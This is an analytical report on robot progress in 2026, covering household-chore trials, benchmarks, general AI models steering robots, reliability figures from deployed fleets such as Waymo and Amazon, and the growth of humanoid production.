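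Each grade describes the best robot for that task, so the table doesn't mean that any one robot could do several of these tasks. Rivière and Denain concluded that transfer was the main bottleneck. Of the six household tasks, they found good evidence of transfer to new homes only for laundry and tidying. After training on data from about 104 homes, π0.5 tidied almost as well as a version trained directly in the test homes.

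They also found that robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but considered this less of an obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is true at the faster end of the range, where a robot working at a third of human speed would do about 47 hours of human work in a seven-day week, more than one full-time employee. At a tenth of human speed it would do only 14 hours, and a company would need nearly three robots to replace one worker. Slowness may not matter in a household, since the robot can work while everyone is out. But in a forecast of total output, the number of robots needed varies by a factor of about three across this range of speeds.

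Several of the grades are now out of date, or at least the reasons for them are:

- **Tidying and laundry.** "Validated in lab" no longer describes the evidence, because Figure has since tested both kinds of work in 30 homes. Sunday Robotics, a competitor, reports that its robot folded 778 of 785 garments. Rivière and Denain had found 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans.
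- **Package sorting.** The February grade relied on a one-hour video of a Figure robot. Tencent Tech reports that Helix 02 later did logistics work autonomously for 200 hours.
- **Small objects.** Rivière and Denain had seen no robot transfer this skill to new objects. The *InsertAnything* policy has since shown such transfer on eight real insertion tasks.
- **Furniture.** The *Play2Perfect* robot can sometimes screw in a table leg, so this step no longer always needs a human helper. A whole piece of furniture still involves many more parts and steps.

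Robots have made less progress in cooking. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics, describes a robot that makes pour-over coffee in about four minutes. To pass Rivière and Denain's test, a robot must make a sandwich, a pasta dish and a salad, and be able to learn similar recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations.

### Figure's trial in 30 homes

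Figure published the largest of these home trials on September 17, 2026. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and tested its Figure 03 humanoid in them, running a new model, Helix 2.5. The company had collected no data in the homes beforehand. It had kept the toys, towels and bedding used in the tests out of the robot's task training, and both an AI model and people checked for overlap.

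Figure had trained a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each chore, using data from other places, and left each version unchanged across all 30 homes. The trial therefore tested zero-shot transfer to new homes and objects, but not to new tasks.

Helix 2.5 had first trained on Index, Figure's collection of recordings of people going about everyday activities. To measure the benefit, Figure ran the same tests with a policy that had the same design and task data but no training on Index. Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, gives the counts:

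| Task | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head of the bed, with the duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
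| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure itself gives the lower total as 9%, so the sixfold jump that Koetsier reported appears to be a rise from about 9% to 56%.

The scoring was strict. The robot got no credit for a partly finished chore, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. The time limits were looser, at one minute per toy and three minutes per towel. *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (Zhidx (智东西), 2026) describes a video in which the robot took more than five minutes to fold four towels.

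Figure ran the trial and published the scores itself. *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (ifanr 爱范儿, 2026) describes the evaluation as blind but names no outside scorer, so the result is best treated as a company's test of its own product. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, posted four hours of video from the homes, which is too short to include every trial. The choice of homes may also have raised the scores. A writer for GeekPark (极客公园), in *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), thought they still looked like 30 well-lit show homes.

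The comparison clearly shows that recordings of people can help a robot in places it has never seen. It is weaker evidence on whether Index is better than other kinds of pretraining, because the 9% policy started from random values, whereas Helix 02 had started from the usual model trained on images and text. A test against a policy that started from that kind of model would be more informative about progress.

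Figure compared Helix 2.5 with Helix 02, though not under matched conditions. According to ifanr, Helix 2.5 needed half as much task data and, in the 30 unfamiliar homes, matched the success rate of a Helix 02 policy trained at its single test site. If so, many of the failures in the new homes may have had little to do with unfamiliarity, since the older model failed about as often at the site where it had trained. Together with π0.5's results after training in about 104 homes, this suggests that for a chore the robot has learned, moving to a new home is becoming a smaller problem than doing the chore reliably anywhere.

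### How far 56% is from useful work

GeekPark reports criticism from two people in the industry. Tony Zhao, chief executive of Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot failed nearly half the time, and wrote that useful work takes both generalization and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, cofounder of the motion-control company Synapticon, said the trial proved that learning by imitation doesn't generalize, because to him generalization means that a system works every time in a new place.

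Zhao's point is hard to dispute. Ensslen's conclusion depends on a definition that very few robots would meet even in their own laboratories. A policy that succeeds 56% of the time in both old and new homes generalizes well but still performs badly, and poor performance may need a different solution from poor generalization.

The whole-task scores also understate how reliably the robot handled each object. If each toy had the same independent chance of success, a 40% chance of putting away all 14 would mean about 94% success per toy. On the same assumption, the towel result implies about 89% per towel. Sunday's robot succeeded with 99.1% of garments, which would give it a 96% chance of folding four in a row. However, Figure's robot also had to put each towel in a basket, and GeekPark cautions that the tests are not directly comparable.

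To tidy the whole room nine times out of ten, Figure's robot would have to fail on fewer than one toy in 130, compared with about one in 16 now. With the exponent of 0.3 from the scaling studies, that would take roughly 1,200 times as much data. GeekPark reports that Figure's Index grows by 35 minutes of human activity every second. That is about 50,000 hours a day, so in ten days it adds as much as Generalist had in total in April 2026. Even so, a thousandfold increase would be hard to sustain, and better recovery from mistakes could be an easier way to reach the same score. Helix 2.5 already backs away and tries again after some failed grasps.

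Figure found that its model improved predictably with more data. It trained four versions on increasing amounts of Index data, with the largest amount eight times the smallest, and predicted the fourth version's result almost exactly from the first three. But the experiment measured only prediction error, not how often the robot finished a chore.

### The claim that robots fail 88% of household tasks

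A widely quoted statistic suggests that robots are much worse at housework than Figure's trial implies. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), reports that robots succeed at "only 12% of real household tasks," compared with 89.4% on RLBench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. It describes a wide gap between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples of the real tasks.

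The 12% also comes from a simulator. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces it to BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark based on household activities, where the top team fully completed 12.4% of its attempts. That result is from the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge. The winning team's report, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), describes a simulated two-armed robot that attempted each of 50 tasks ten times, from varied starting conditions, in software called OmniGibson. The tasks took 6.6 minutes on average, and the longest task averaged 14 minutes.

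The difference between 89.4% and 12.4% is probably due to the length of the household tasks. A robot may have to cross several rooms, open appliances and handle many objects, and one error can spoil the result. The difference does not measure the reality gap because, although the activities are realistic, no physical robot entered a home. The test is also a poor measure of how robots cope with unfamiliar work, because the teams had 200 demonstrations of every task.

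The results look somewhat better with partial credit. On the contest's main score, called Q, a robot gets 1 for finishing a task and otherwise the fraction of the goals it met. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) lists Q-scores of 0.260 and 0.251 for the top two teams in 2025, so the best robot met about a quarter of the goals on average.

A forecaster who starts from the 88% failure rate is also using an outdated simulated result. For 2026 the organizers doubled the set to 100 tasks and cut the time limit from 2 to 1.5 times the length of the average human demonstration. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) report in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that their entry fully completed 27.3% of attempts and came ninth. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* completed 45.4% of attempts on the contest's public test set and succeeded at least once on 88 of the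 100 tasks. The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain because teams can tune their systems to a public set and the two contests differed in several ways.

The Shanghai team also tested its action model on real robots, using 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings. The model succeeded in 58% of trials, compared with 27% for π0.5. That rate and Figure's 56% are much better starting points for estimating what robots can do in real homes, although both come from a few chores that the robots had trained for.

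### General AI models in charge of robots

A robot in an unfamiliar place also has to handle situations its training doesn't cover. General AI models may help, because they contain a great deal of knowledge about homes and workplaces and can write programs. Anthropic tested how well such models control robots without special robotics training.

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) connected Claude models and several competitors to simulated robots in different ways. They paused the simulation while a model decided what to do. Without the pauses, the models would have been much too slow, since controlling a walking robot's joints takes about 83 commands per second and the models could give only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds.

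Even with unlimited time to think, the models mostly failed at direct control. No model got a G1 humanoid to stand up from the floor. In kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove, the models saw camera images and chose each movement of a robot arm's gripper. They succeeded in 0% to 5.5% of attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview succeeded most often.

The models struggled partly because they misjudged where things were. The team gave them a cursor to place on the gripper camera's image, which told them what object was there and how far away it was. This raised Mythos Preview's success on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. For a walking robot, a compass reading helped every model, while most added views of the scene did little.

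The models did far better when a trained policy handled the movements. They steered a simulated four-legged robot by setting its speed and direction, while a trained policy controlled the walking. Mythos Preview scored up to 54 out of 100 across eleven navigation tasks, and the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 38 to 40. In the kitchen, a vision-language-action model called MolmoAct proposed each arm movement, and the general model could accept, change or replace it. Every general model was much more successful with MolmoAct than alone.

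However, MolmoAct did even better without a supervisor. The general models often overruled MolmoAct when it was right, and Mythos Preview did so more than some weaker models. Supervision helped only on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone, where Mythos Preview succeeded in a significant share of attempts. A general model therefore seems most useful in unfamiliar situations where a trained policy fails, provided the general model can detect those situations.

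The tests on a physical robot were few and informal, but they revealed basic mistakes. Every model failed to guide a four-legged Unitree Go2 through one lap of the office corridors. Claude Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can, classified it as out of the way, and steered the robot into it. The robot then dragged the can for a couple of meters. Grok 4.1 Fast steered toward its target's reflection in a glass door until someone stopped the robot.

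General models are already much better at the engineering around a robot. In August 2025, Anthropic asked two teams of employees with no robotics expertise to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the same work to Claude Opus 4.7, while a researcher only plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. It finished the four tasks that both teams had completed, such as connecting to the robot's camera, in an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the other team 361.

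Claude still could not fetch the ball, because it got the robot behind the ball but couldn't control the pushes well enough to bring it back. The original volunteers' programs had also failed at this, though a more experienced researcher later wrote one that worked. If the result carries over to industrial robots, AI could remove much of the expert labor of setting them up in new workplaces, even before AI can do the delicate work itself.

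Newer models have already surpassed some of these results, at least in simulation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months after *Claude plays robotics*. Larchenko and colleagues used it to control the robot on 14 of the 100 household tasks in the BEHAVIOR contest, where it averaged a Q-score of 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their trained policy. They had picked tasks on which Astra did better in their own trials, and it had practiced on training versions of them, so the gap doesn't measure its advantage on housework in general. On another benchmark, RoboDojo, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports that Astra ranked above all 40 public robot policies in the comparison but still had weaknesses in precise and fast movements.

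A supervisor adds less when the policy is already good. The Shanghai team's trained policies fully completed 40.6% of the household attempts alone and 45.4% when a general model with diagnostic tools guided them after failures. Some of the larger gains came from training the robot to recover. When the coffee-making robot mishandled its paper filter, trying again worked in 14 of 100 trials at one step and 8 of 100 at another. Adding a small network that took the failed attempt into account raised these to 94 and 82. The network can correct mistakes quickly because it doesn't consult a large model, but someone has to train it on that kind of failure. For mistakes nobody anticipated, the robot would need help from a general model or a person.

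## Records of deployed fleets

A company that runs robots for customers learns how long repairs take and how often the robots need human help. Most trials end before anyone has to pay for that help. The company also sees failures that occur only once in several thousand attempts.

### What a failure costs

RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* describes a warehouse robot that packed 165 items an hour. At that pace, a robot would pack 3,300 items in a 20-hour day. A 99% success rate per item would mean 33 failures a day, and a 99.9% rate would mean about three.

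The help this takes, in hours of human work per hour of robot work, is

H = r(1 − p)t,

where r is the number of items per hour, p is the success rate, and t is the time a person spends on each failure. With an illustrative three minutes per failure, H is about five minutes per hour at 99% and 30 seconds at 99.9%. One person could then look after at most 12 robots in the first case and about 120 in the second. The practical numbers are lower, because failures sometimes coincide and robots stand idle until someone is free.

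At $20 an hour, the help costs $1.65 per robot-hour even at 99% reliability, which many customers could accept. But if every failure ruined a $30 item, a robot at 99% would destroy $990 worth of goods a day, more than twice the $400 that a person would earn for 20 hours of work. At 99.9%, the loss would be $99 a day. Robots can therefore start paid work handling towels, which survive being dropped, long before they can do the same with glassware.

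Robots also break down. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a research fleet of 96 robots in which a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or about once per robot every 35 hours. Faults took up only 1.3% of robot time, an average of 27 minutes each, and the team's software automatically restarted failed robot programs. Faults at this rate are easy to manage when the robots are all in one building, but a home robot that worked two hours a day would fail every two and a half weeks, and some of those faults would need a technician's visit.

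### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis have the longest record of any robot that works among the public. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. In 2015 a legally blind passenger rode alone in one of its cars through Austin, Texas. Waymo, which grew out of the project, opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020.

Simulation played a large part in this. By 2020 Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads and 15 billion in simulation, where engineers can replay a dangerous moment many times with small changes. Driving suits this method for the same reasons walking does. Rivière and Denain point out that navigation doesn't require managing contact forces, and that a robot can be 10 centimeters off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

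Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. The figure is approximate because the company keeps its exact fleet sizes secret (Herger, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, 2026). The service covered 14 cities in September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026), and its cars drive 50 million driverless miles a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). It is also spreading faster than before, with one expansion taking about a week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

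The most detailed figures come from California, where Waymo has to report to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyzes the third quarter of 2026. Waymo completed 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Its cars had 201 collisions in 33.3 million miles, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable data. The count includes any contact, however minor, so it can't be compared with police or insurance records of human driving. It does show that measuring rare failures takes a lot of driving, since at one collision per 166,000 miles, a 100,000-mile test program could easily have had none.

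Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in the quarter, about four times per 100 rides or once every 206 miles. Suppose, for illustration, that each case took two minutes and the cars averaged 15 miles per hour. A car would then need about one minute of help every seven hours of driving. Remote help would then be a very small fraction of the labor the cars replace, though Waymo also has to pay for cleaning, charging and repairs.

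In that quarter, the cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, or that cars were getting into position for new areas. Either way, a forecaster who multiplied the number of robots by their speed would greatly overestimate the useful work. Waymo also stopped driving on freeways for more than two months, and weekly rides in California dropped by about 9% between June and the July–August average. Because all the cars in a fleet run much the same software, one unsolved problem can stop all of them from doing a whole category of work at once.

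### Warehouses

Amazon had more than a million robots by October 2026, but most of them carry shelves or parcels. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports in *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) that only a few thousand have arms that pick things up. Amazon expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026.

Vulcan, one of the newer arms, reaches into crowded fabric shelves, including compartments so high that a person needs a ladder. Between January and March 2025, it succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts to remove an item, or 90.9%. About 19.4% of requests went to people without an attempt because the software could not plan a way to get the item. If each of the other requests led to one attempt, Vulcan completed about 73% of Amazon's requests. After each failure, a mobile robot has to carry the whole shelf to a person.

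That is far below the reliability Rivière and Denain report from interviews with roboticists, who estimated that such warehouse deployments are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. The roboticists may have had easier jobs in mind, such as unloading cardboard boxes from a container. They may also have counted only failures that do harm.

Amazon's own data on the reverse job, putting items onto the shelves, fits the second explanation. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025), in *Stow*, describe robots that had put away more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse. People checked the outcome of the latest 100,000 attempts:

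| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85.9% |
| Item not stored, but still in the gripper for another try | 9.3% |
| Item dropped on the floor | 3.8% |
| Item damaged | 0.2% |
| Other defect, such as an item sticking out | 0.8% |

A laboratory would report a success rate of 86%. For Amazon, a failure in the second row wastes 18 to 20 seconds on average, but even rare damage can make the system unprofitable. Amazon's warehouse workers do this job more than 14 billion times a year, and damage at this rate across all of that work would ruin about 34 million items.

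Many of the failures would have been hard to think of when designing a simulator. Elastic bands across the shelves sometimes threw an item back out. The pages of a book caught on the item next to it and folded backwards. A clear plastic package, half hidden behind the lip of a compartment, jammed the other items when the robot pushed.

The robots stored 224 items an hour in March 2025, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. They use special hardware instead of humanlike dexterity. One machine holds the elastic bands open, a metal plank pushes the stored items aside, and small conveyor belts in the gripper feed the new item in. A person still checks each incoming item and supplies three robot stations.

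General models may replace some of this engineering. Press reports in December 2026 described a 62-billion-parameter Amazon model running on 500 robots. The model is about six times the size of the largest one in Xiaomi's scaling tests, and the trial used far more robots than any in the research on robot foundation models.

### Laundries and packing stations

DYNA, a robotics startup, has one of the better commercial records for handling soft objects. Rivière and Denain report that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in a 24-hour run without human help, at about 60% of human speed and with 99.4% success. Its robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. About 2,000 towels failed, or 22 a day, but someone can refold a towel in seconds. The scale is still small, since three robots working at the pace of the napkin run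 could have folded all the towels.

Physical Intelligence (2026) published results from two companies that run its models at customers' sites. Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack online orders in warehouses. Both companies have remote staff who step in when a robot gets stuck. According to RoboHorizon, Physical Intelligence's cofounder Sergey Levine said the laundry robot ran autonomously 92% of the time. An Ultra robot worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, but that shift was chosen for a video, so the average may be lower.

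A robot that works without help 92% of the time needs about 96 minutes of help in a 20-hour day, so one person could cover 12 robots at most. That already removes most of the labor, as long as the robot works nearly as fast as a person. But the share of working time that requires help is roughly 30 times the estimate above for robotaxis.

These customers' sites were chosen to suit the robots, and the same kind of model can do much worse elsewhere. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how Siemens engineers adapted π0.5 to a packaging job at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tuck it into a box so that the lid would close. The team installed extra lights, fixed the box and bin in place, and recorded 2,535 examples, about ten hours of data. The success rate fell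 short of their expectations. In the final tests, each bin held 30 bags, and the breakdown of errors is consistent with 13 failures per bin, or a success rate of about 57%.

In 65% of the failures, part of the bag's contents stayed on top of the product. People avoid this by shaking the bag first, but the team had to omit that step because the policy had no memory and could not keep track of a repeated motion. Poor camera views caused many of the other errors. The engineers had only about two weeks on site, so the result is better evidence of how much work a new installation takes than of what the model could eventually do. It also contrasts sharply with the 99% that Generalist reached on packing phones with an hour of robot data, but phones are rigid and opaque, and Generalist chose its own tasks.

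### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Humanoids have much shorter records. BMW has tested Figure's robots at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they move parts from containers into trolleys. A BMW logistics executive said in August 2026 that "they're still slower than humans" (Carscoops, *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*). The Chinese battery maker CATL claims that humanoids plugging connectors into battery packs achieve 99% reliability at human speed, according to Rivière and Denain. That would be impressive because the cables bend and sag.

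*Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker*, a marketing company's ranking (New Market Pitch, 2026), reports that Agility's Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, or plastic crates, under a paid contract at the logistics company GXO. At an illustrative rate of 100 totes an hour, one robot working 20 hours a day could move 100,000 in 50 days.

GXO also has a much larger plan with Apptronik, another humanoid maker. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the companies will test Apptronik's Apollo robots in live warehouses from 2027, on jobs such as picking, packing and sorting. If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity and safety, the companies intend to deploy up to 1,000 of them over four years, starting in North America in late 2027. A forecaster should therefore not count the 1,000 robots as orders.

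Humanoids also have to compete with simpler machines. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, called them a potential "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", according to Carscoops. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. If companies choose such machines instead, physical automation could still be fast, but the number of humanoids at work would be a poor measure of it.

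### Whether deployment feeds itself

Robotics companies often argue that deployment will speed itself up, because data from deployed robots improves policies, and better policies lead to more deployment. A thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 7.3 million hours a year, more than 14 times what Generalist had in April 2026. If those hours were as varied as Generalist's, adding them to its data would cut errors by a little more than half, based on the exponent of 0.3 from the scaling studies. But a packing robot repeats the same few actions over a million times a year, so most of the recordings would add very little.

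Records of failures are more useful than records of successes. At 99% success, 1,000 robots packing 165 items an hour would fail 33,000 times a day, which is enough to reveal problems that would not appear in any laboratory. As the robots improve, failures fall to 3,300 a day at 99.9% success, and examples of each remaining type become harder to collect.

Several companies have measured the benefit of fleet data, and so far the gains in ordinary operation have been modest. Amazon's Robin arms sort several million packages a day, according to *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023). Huxiu reports that a model trained on records of real picks to choose the next package raised the success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%. That is about a fifth fewer failures, or roughly 43,000 fewer a day if we assume 3 million daily picks. In a randomized comparison,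 Hudson and colleagues found that a similar model for choosing items and shelf spaces raised the stowing rate from 308 to 326 items an hour. Amazon also trained a traffic-control model called DeepFleet on the movements of its mobile robots, and it is expected to improve travel time by 10%, according to Robotics 24/7's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model to power its robotic fleet*.

Ambi Robotics has trained robots in simulation since 2018, which let it put more than 80 parcel-sorting machines to work without first collecting much real data. By January 2025 those machines had recorded 200,000 hours. In *PRIME-1*, Satish, Mahler and Goldberg describe a model pretrained on about a tenth of that data. Compared with the company's previous best model, its error was 19% lower in judging depth and 16% lower in predicting whether a grasp would succeed. Simulation thus made the robots good enough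 for customers to pay for, and the fleet data then improved their predictions, though the effect on sorting could be smaller.

Larger gains came from adding a fleet's data to the pretraining of a general model. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's recordings, interventions per load of laundry fell by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. Halving the error with general data alone would take ten times as much of it, and Weave's recordings were probably a far smaller addition. An hour of data from the job itself therefore seems to reduce errors as much as many hours of data from elsewhere.

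The largest improvement comes from the research fleet of 96 robots. The method in *Learning from Fleet Experience* makes direct use of failures:

1. A robot fails, and a person marks the attempt as a failure.
2. The software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end of the attempt.
3. It searches the whole fleet's successful attempts for moments when the scene and the robot's posture looked most alike.
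4. The policy then trains more often on what the successful robots did at those moments, and the new version goes back to the fleet.

Success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 25 failures in 120 trials to 2. Two failures in 120 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6%. Larger fleets generally did better. The robots needed no new demonstrations at this stage, but people still judged every attempt and reset the scene. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, which used 16 robots to train one policy on eight tasks, such as making tea and restocking groceries. The policy reached 95% success on average, typically after a few hours of practice.

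The loop therefore works, at least for jobs that robots already do, but there is much less evidence that it helps them learn new ones. In nearly all of these cases, the developers measured the gain on the same job that supplied the data. When Satish and colleagues pretrained their depth model on public images from other settings, its error was 23% higher than with images from their own fleet. If that pattern holds generally, data from parcel sorting will do little to help robots learn housework.

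Normal operation also limits what can be learned from a fleet. Amazon's stowing robots usually put the largest item into the smallest space that would hold it, so their data often covered only a small part of what they could have done. To widen the data, Hudson and colleagues had the robots try riskier or random choices up to 5% of the time, which lowered productivity somewhat. They also had to collect the data again whenever engineers changed the robots' behavior.

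### From laboratory success to wide use

Amazon provides a second long case, after Waymo. The company ran public contests in which robots picked items from shelves. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) surveyed the 26 teams in the first contest. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) reports that the winner that year handled about 100 items an hour, a quarter of human speed. The contests used tens of different items, whereas a real warehouse holds over a million.

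| Case | Early success | Later use | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | First passenger alone on public roads, 2015 | About 4,000 cars, 2026 | 11 |
| Warehouse shelves | Contest winner at a quarter of human speed, 2016 | Stowing at 92% of human speed in one warehouse, 2025 | 9 |
| Parcel sorting (Ambi) | Training in simulation begins, 2018 | More than 80 machines, early 2025 | About 7 |
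| Humanoids at GXO (Apptronik) | Partnership begins, 2024 | Up to 1,000 robots by about 2030, if trials succeed | About 6 |

The starting points and scales of use differ too much for a meaningful average, but none of these technologies went from a convincing demonstration to thousands of machines in two or three years. The table leaves out projects that ended before reaching that scale. Greenawalt's *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (2025) announced Amazon's multi-armed robot Blue Jay in October 2025. Amazon had stopped using the robot by the following February, although it kept the underlying technology.

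Later cases could well be faster. Waymo had to show that its cars would very rarely hurt anyone, and it needed the state's permission to expand in California, whereas a towel-folding robot can start work with a 99% success rate. Developers can also begin with a pretrained model, while Amazon's engineers spent years on software and hardware for one kind of shelf. Two companies already use Physical Intelligence's models on different robots for different jobs, and Ultra says its robots begin useful work within hours of arriving at a workstation. AI systems that write code should shorten the engineering further. Fleets can also grow quickly once a system works. Stumpf writes that Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would mean its fleet doubling about every six months.

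Other differences could make later cases slower. Driving is a single task with an enormous market, so one policy can repay many years of spending. Manual work consists of thousands of smaller jobs, and the Siemens trial suggests each may still need its own fixtures, cameras and recovery data. Driving also avoids the contact forces that simulators get wrong. Waymo can fit its sensors and computers to vans that the carmaker Zeekr already builds, but a humanoid company with a reliable policy would still have to wait for its own factories and parts.

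## Production figures and the supply of parts

If a policy that could do most manual work appeared tomorrow, its developer could copy it to every suitable robot within days, but there would be very few such robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an April study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that factories built about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, while billions of people do physical work. They examine how quickly production could catch up after such a jump in ability, assuming nearly unlimited demand and money, with people still running the factories.

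### Current output

| Type of robot | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière put little weight on the humanoid trend. Growing from a few hundred machines to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The four-legged trend is more reliable because those robots are bought for practical work such as inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers have also cut the price of four-legged robots by more than 90% relative to the American company Boston Dynamics.

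Humanoid production has kept growing fast since then. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, for a total of over 38,000 in the first three quarters, according to Prime's *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026).

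Output was 16,000 in 2025. A doubling time of six months would raise it to 64,000 for the whole of 2026, and nine months would raise it to about 40,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, a doubling time of just under seven months. Growth looks slightly slower based on the third quarter alone, when output was 45% above the quarterly average for the first half, a pace that doubles output in about eight months.

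Other firms' counts differ widely. For the first half of the year, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates from 19,100 robots worldwide to a Chinese industry alliance's count of more than 30,000 from Chinese manufacturers alone. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) reports that the market researcher IDC counted nearly 25,000. The highest figure is 57% above the lowest, but at a doubling time of six months that gap is only four months of growth. The growth rate therefore matters much more than the exact starting point for a forecast that runs to 2030.

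### What buyers do with humanoids

Few of these robots do physical work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of first-half shipments went to entertainment, research, or recording training data. Another 19% went to service jobs such as guiding visitors, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. About 4,000 of the 22,000 robots therefore went to factories and warehouses, and some of those were in pilot projects.

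TechNode (2026) reports a different estimate, in which industrial and commercial uses made up over 70% of shipments. Much of the difference may come from how the categories are defined, since a robot rented out to dance in a shopping mall could count as either commercial use or entertainment. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

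The shipment figures are therefore good evidence that manufacturers can expand quickly, but weak evidence that humanoids are replacing labor. This kind of demand could also shrink suddenly. Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026) reports that investment in the sector fell from 35.4 billion yuan in June to 8.7 billion in October. If shipments stalled in 2027, that wouldn't by itself show that robots had stopped improving.

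### Past demand shocks

To estimate how much faster production could grow if robots became useful for most manual work, Denain and Rivière looked at cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a complex product. They compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after the shock.

| Case | Yearly growth factor before | Yearly growth factor after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
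| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by roughly 1.4 to 2.2. Four-legged robots, for example, double every 10 months, which is a factor of 2.3 a year. A shock would raise that factor to between 3.2 and 5.1, shortening the doubling time to about five to seven months. For arms, drones and wheeled robots, they estimate doubling times of 10 to 16 months after a shock.

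They then apply this to humanoids in a scenario where the shock comes at the end of 2027. They assume output will be about 200,000 a year by then, and growth will have slowed to a doubling time of about nine months. Three years of accelerated growth would bring output to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

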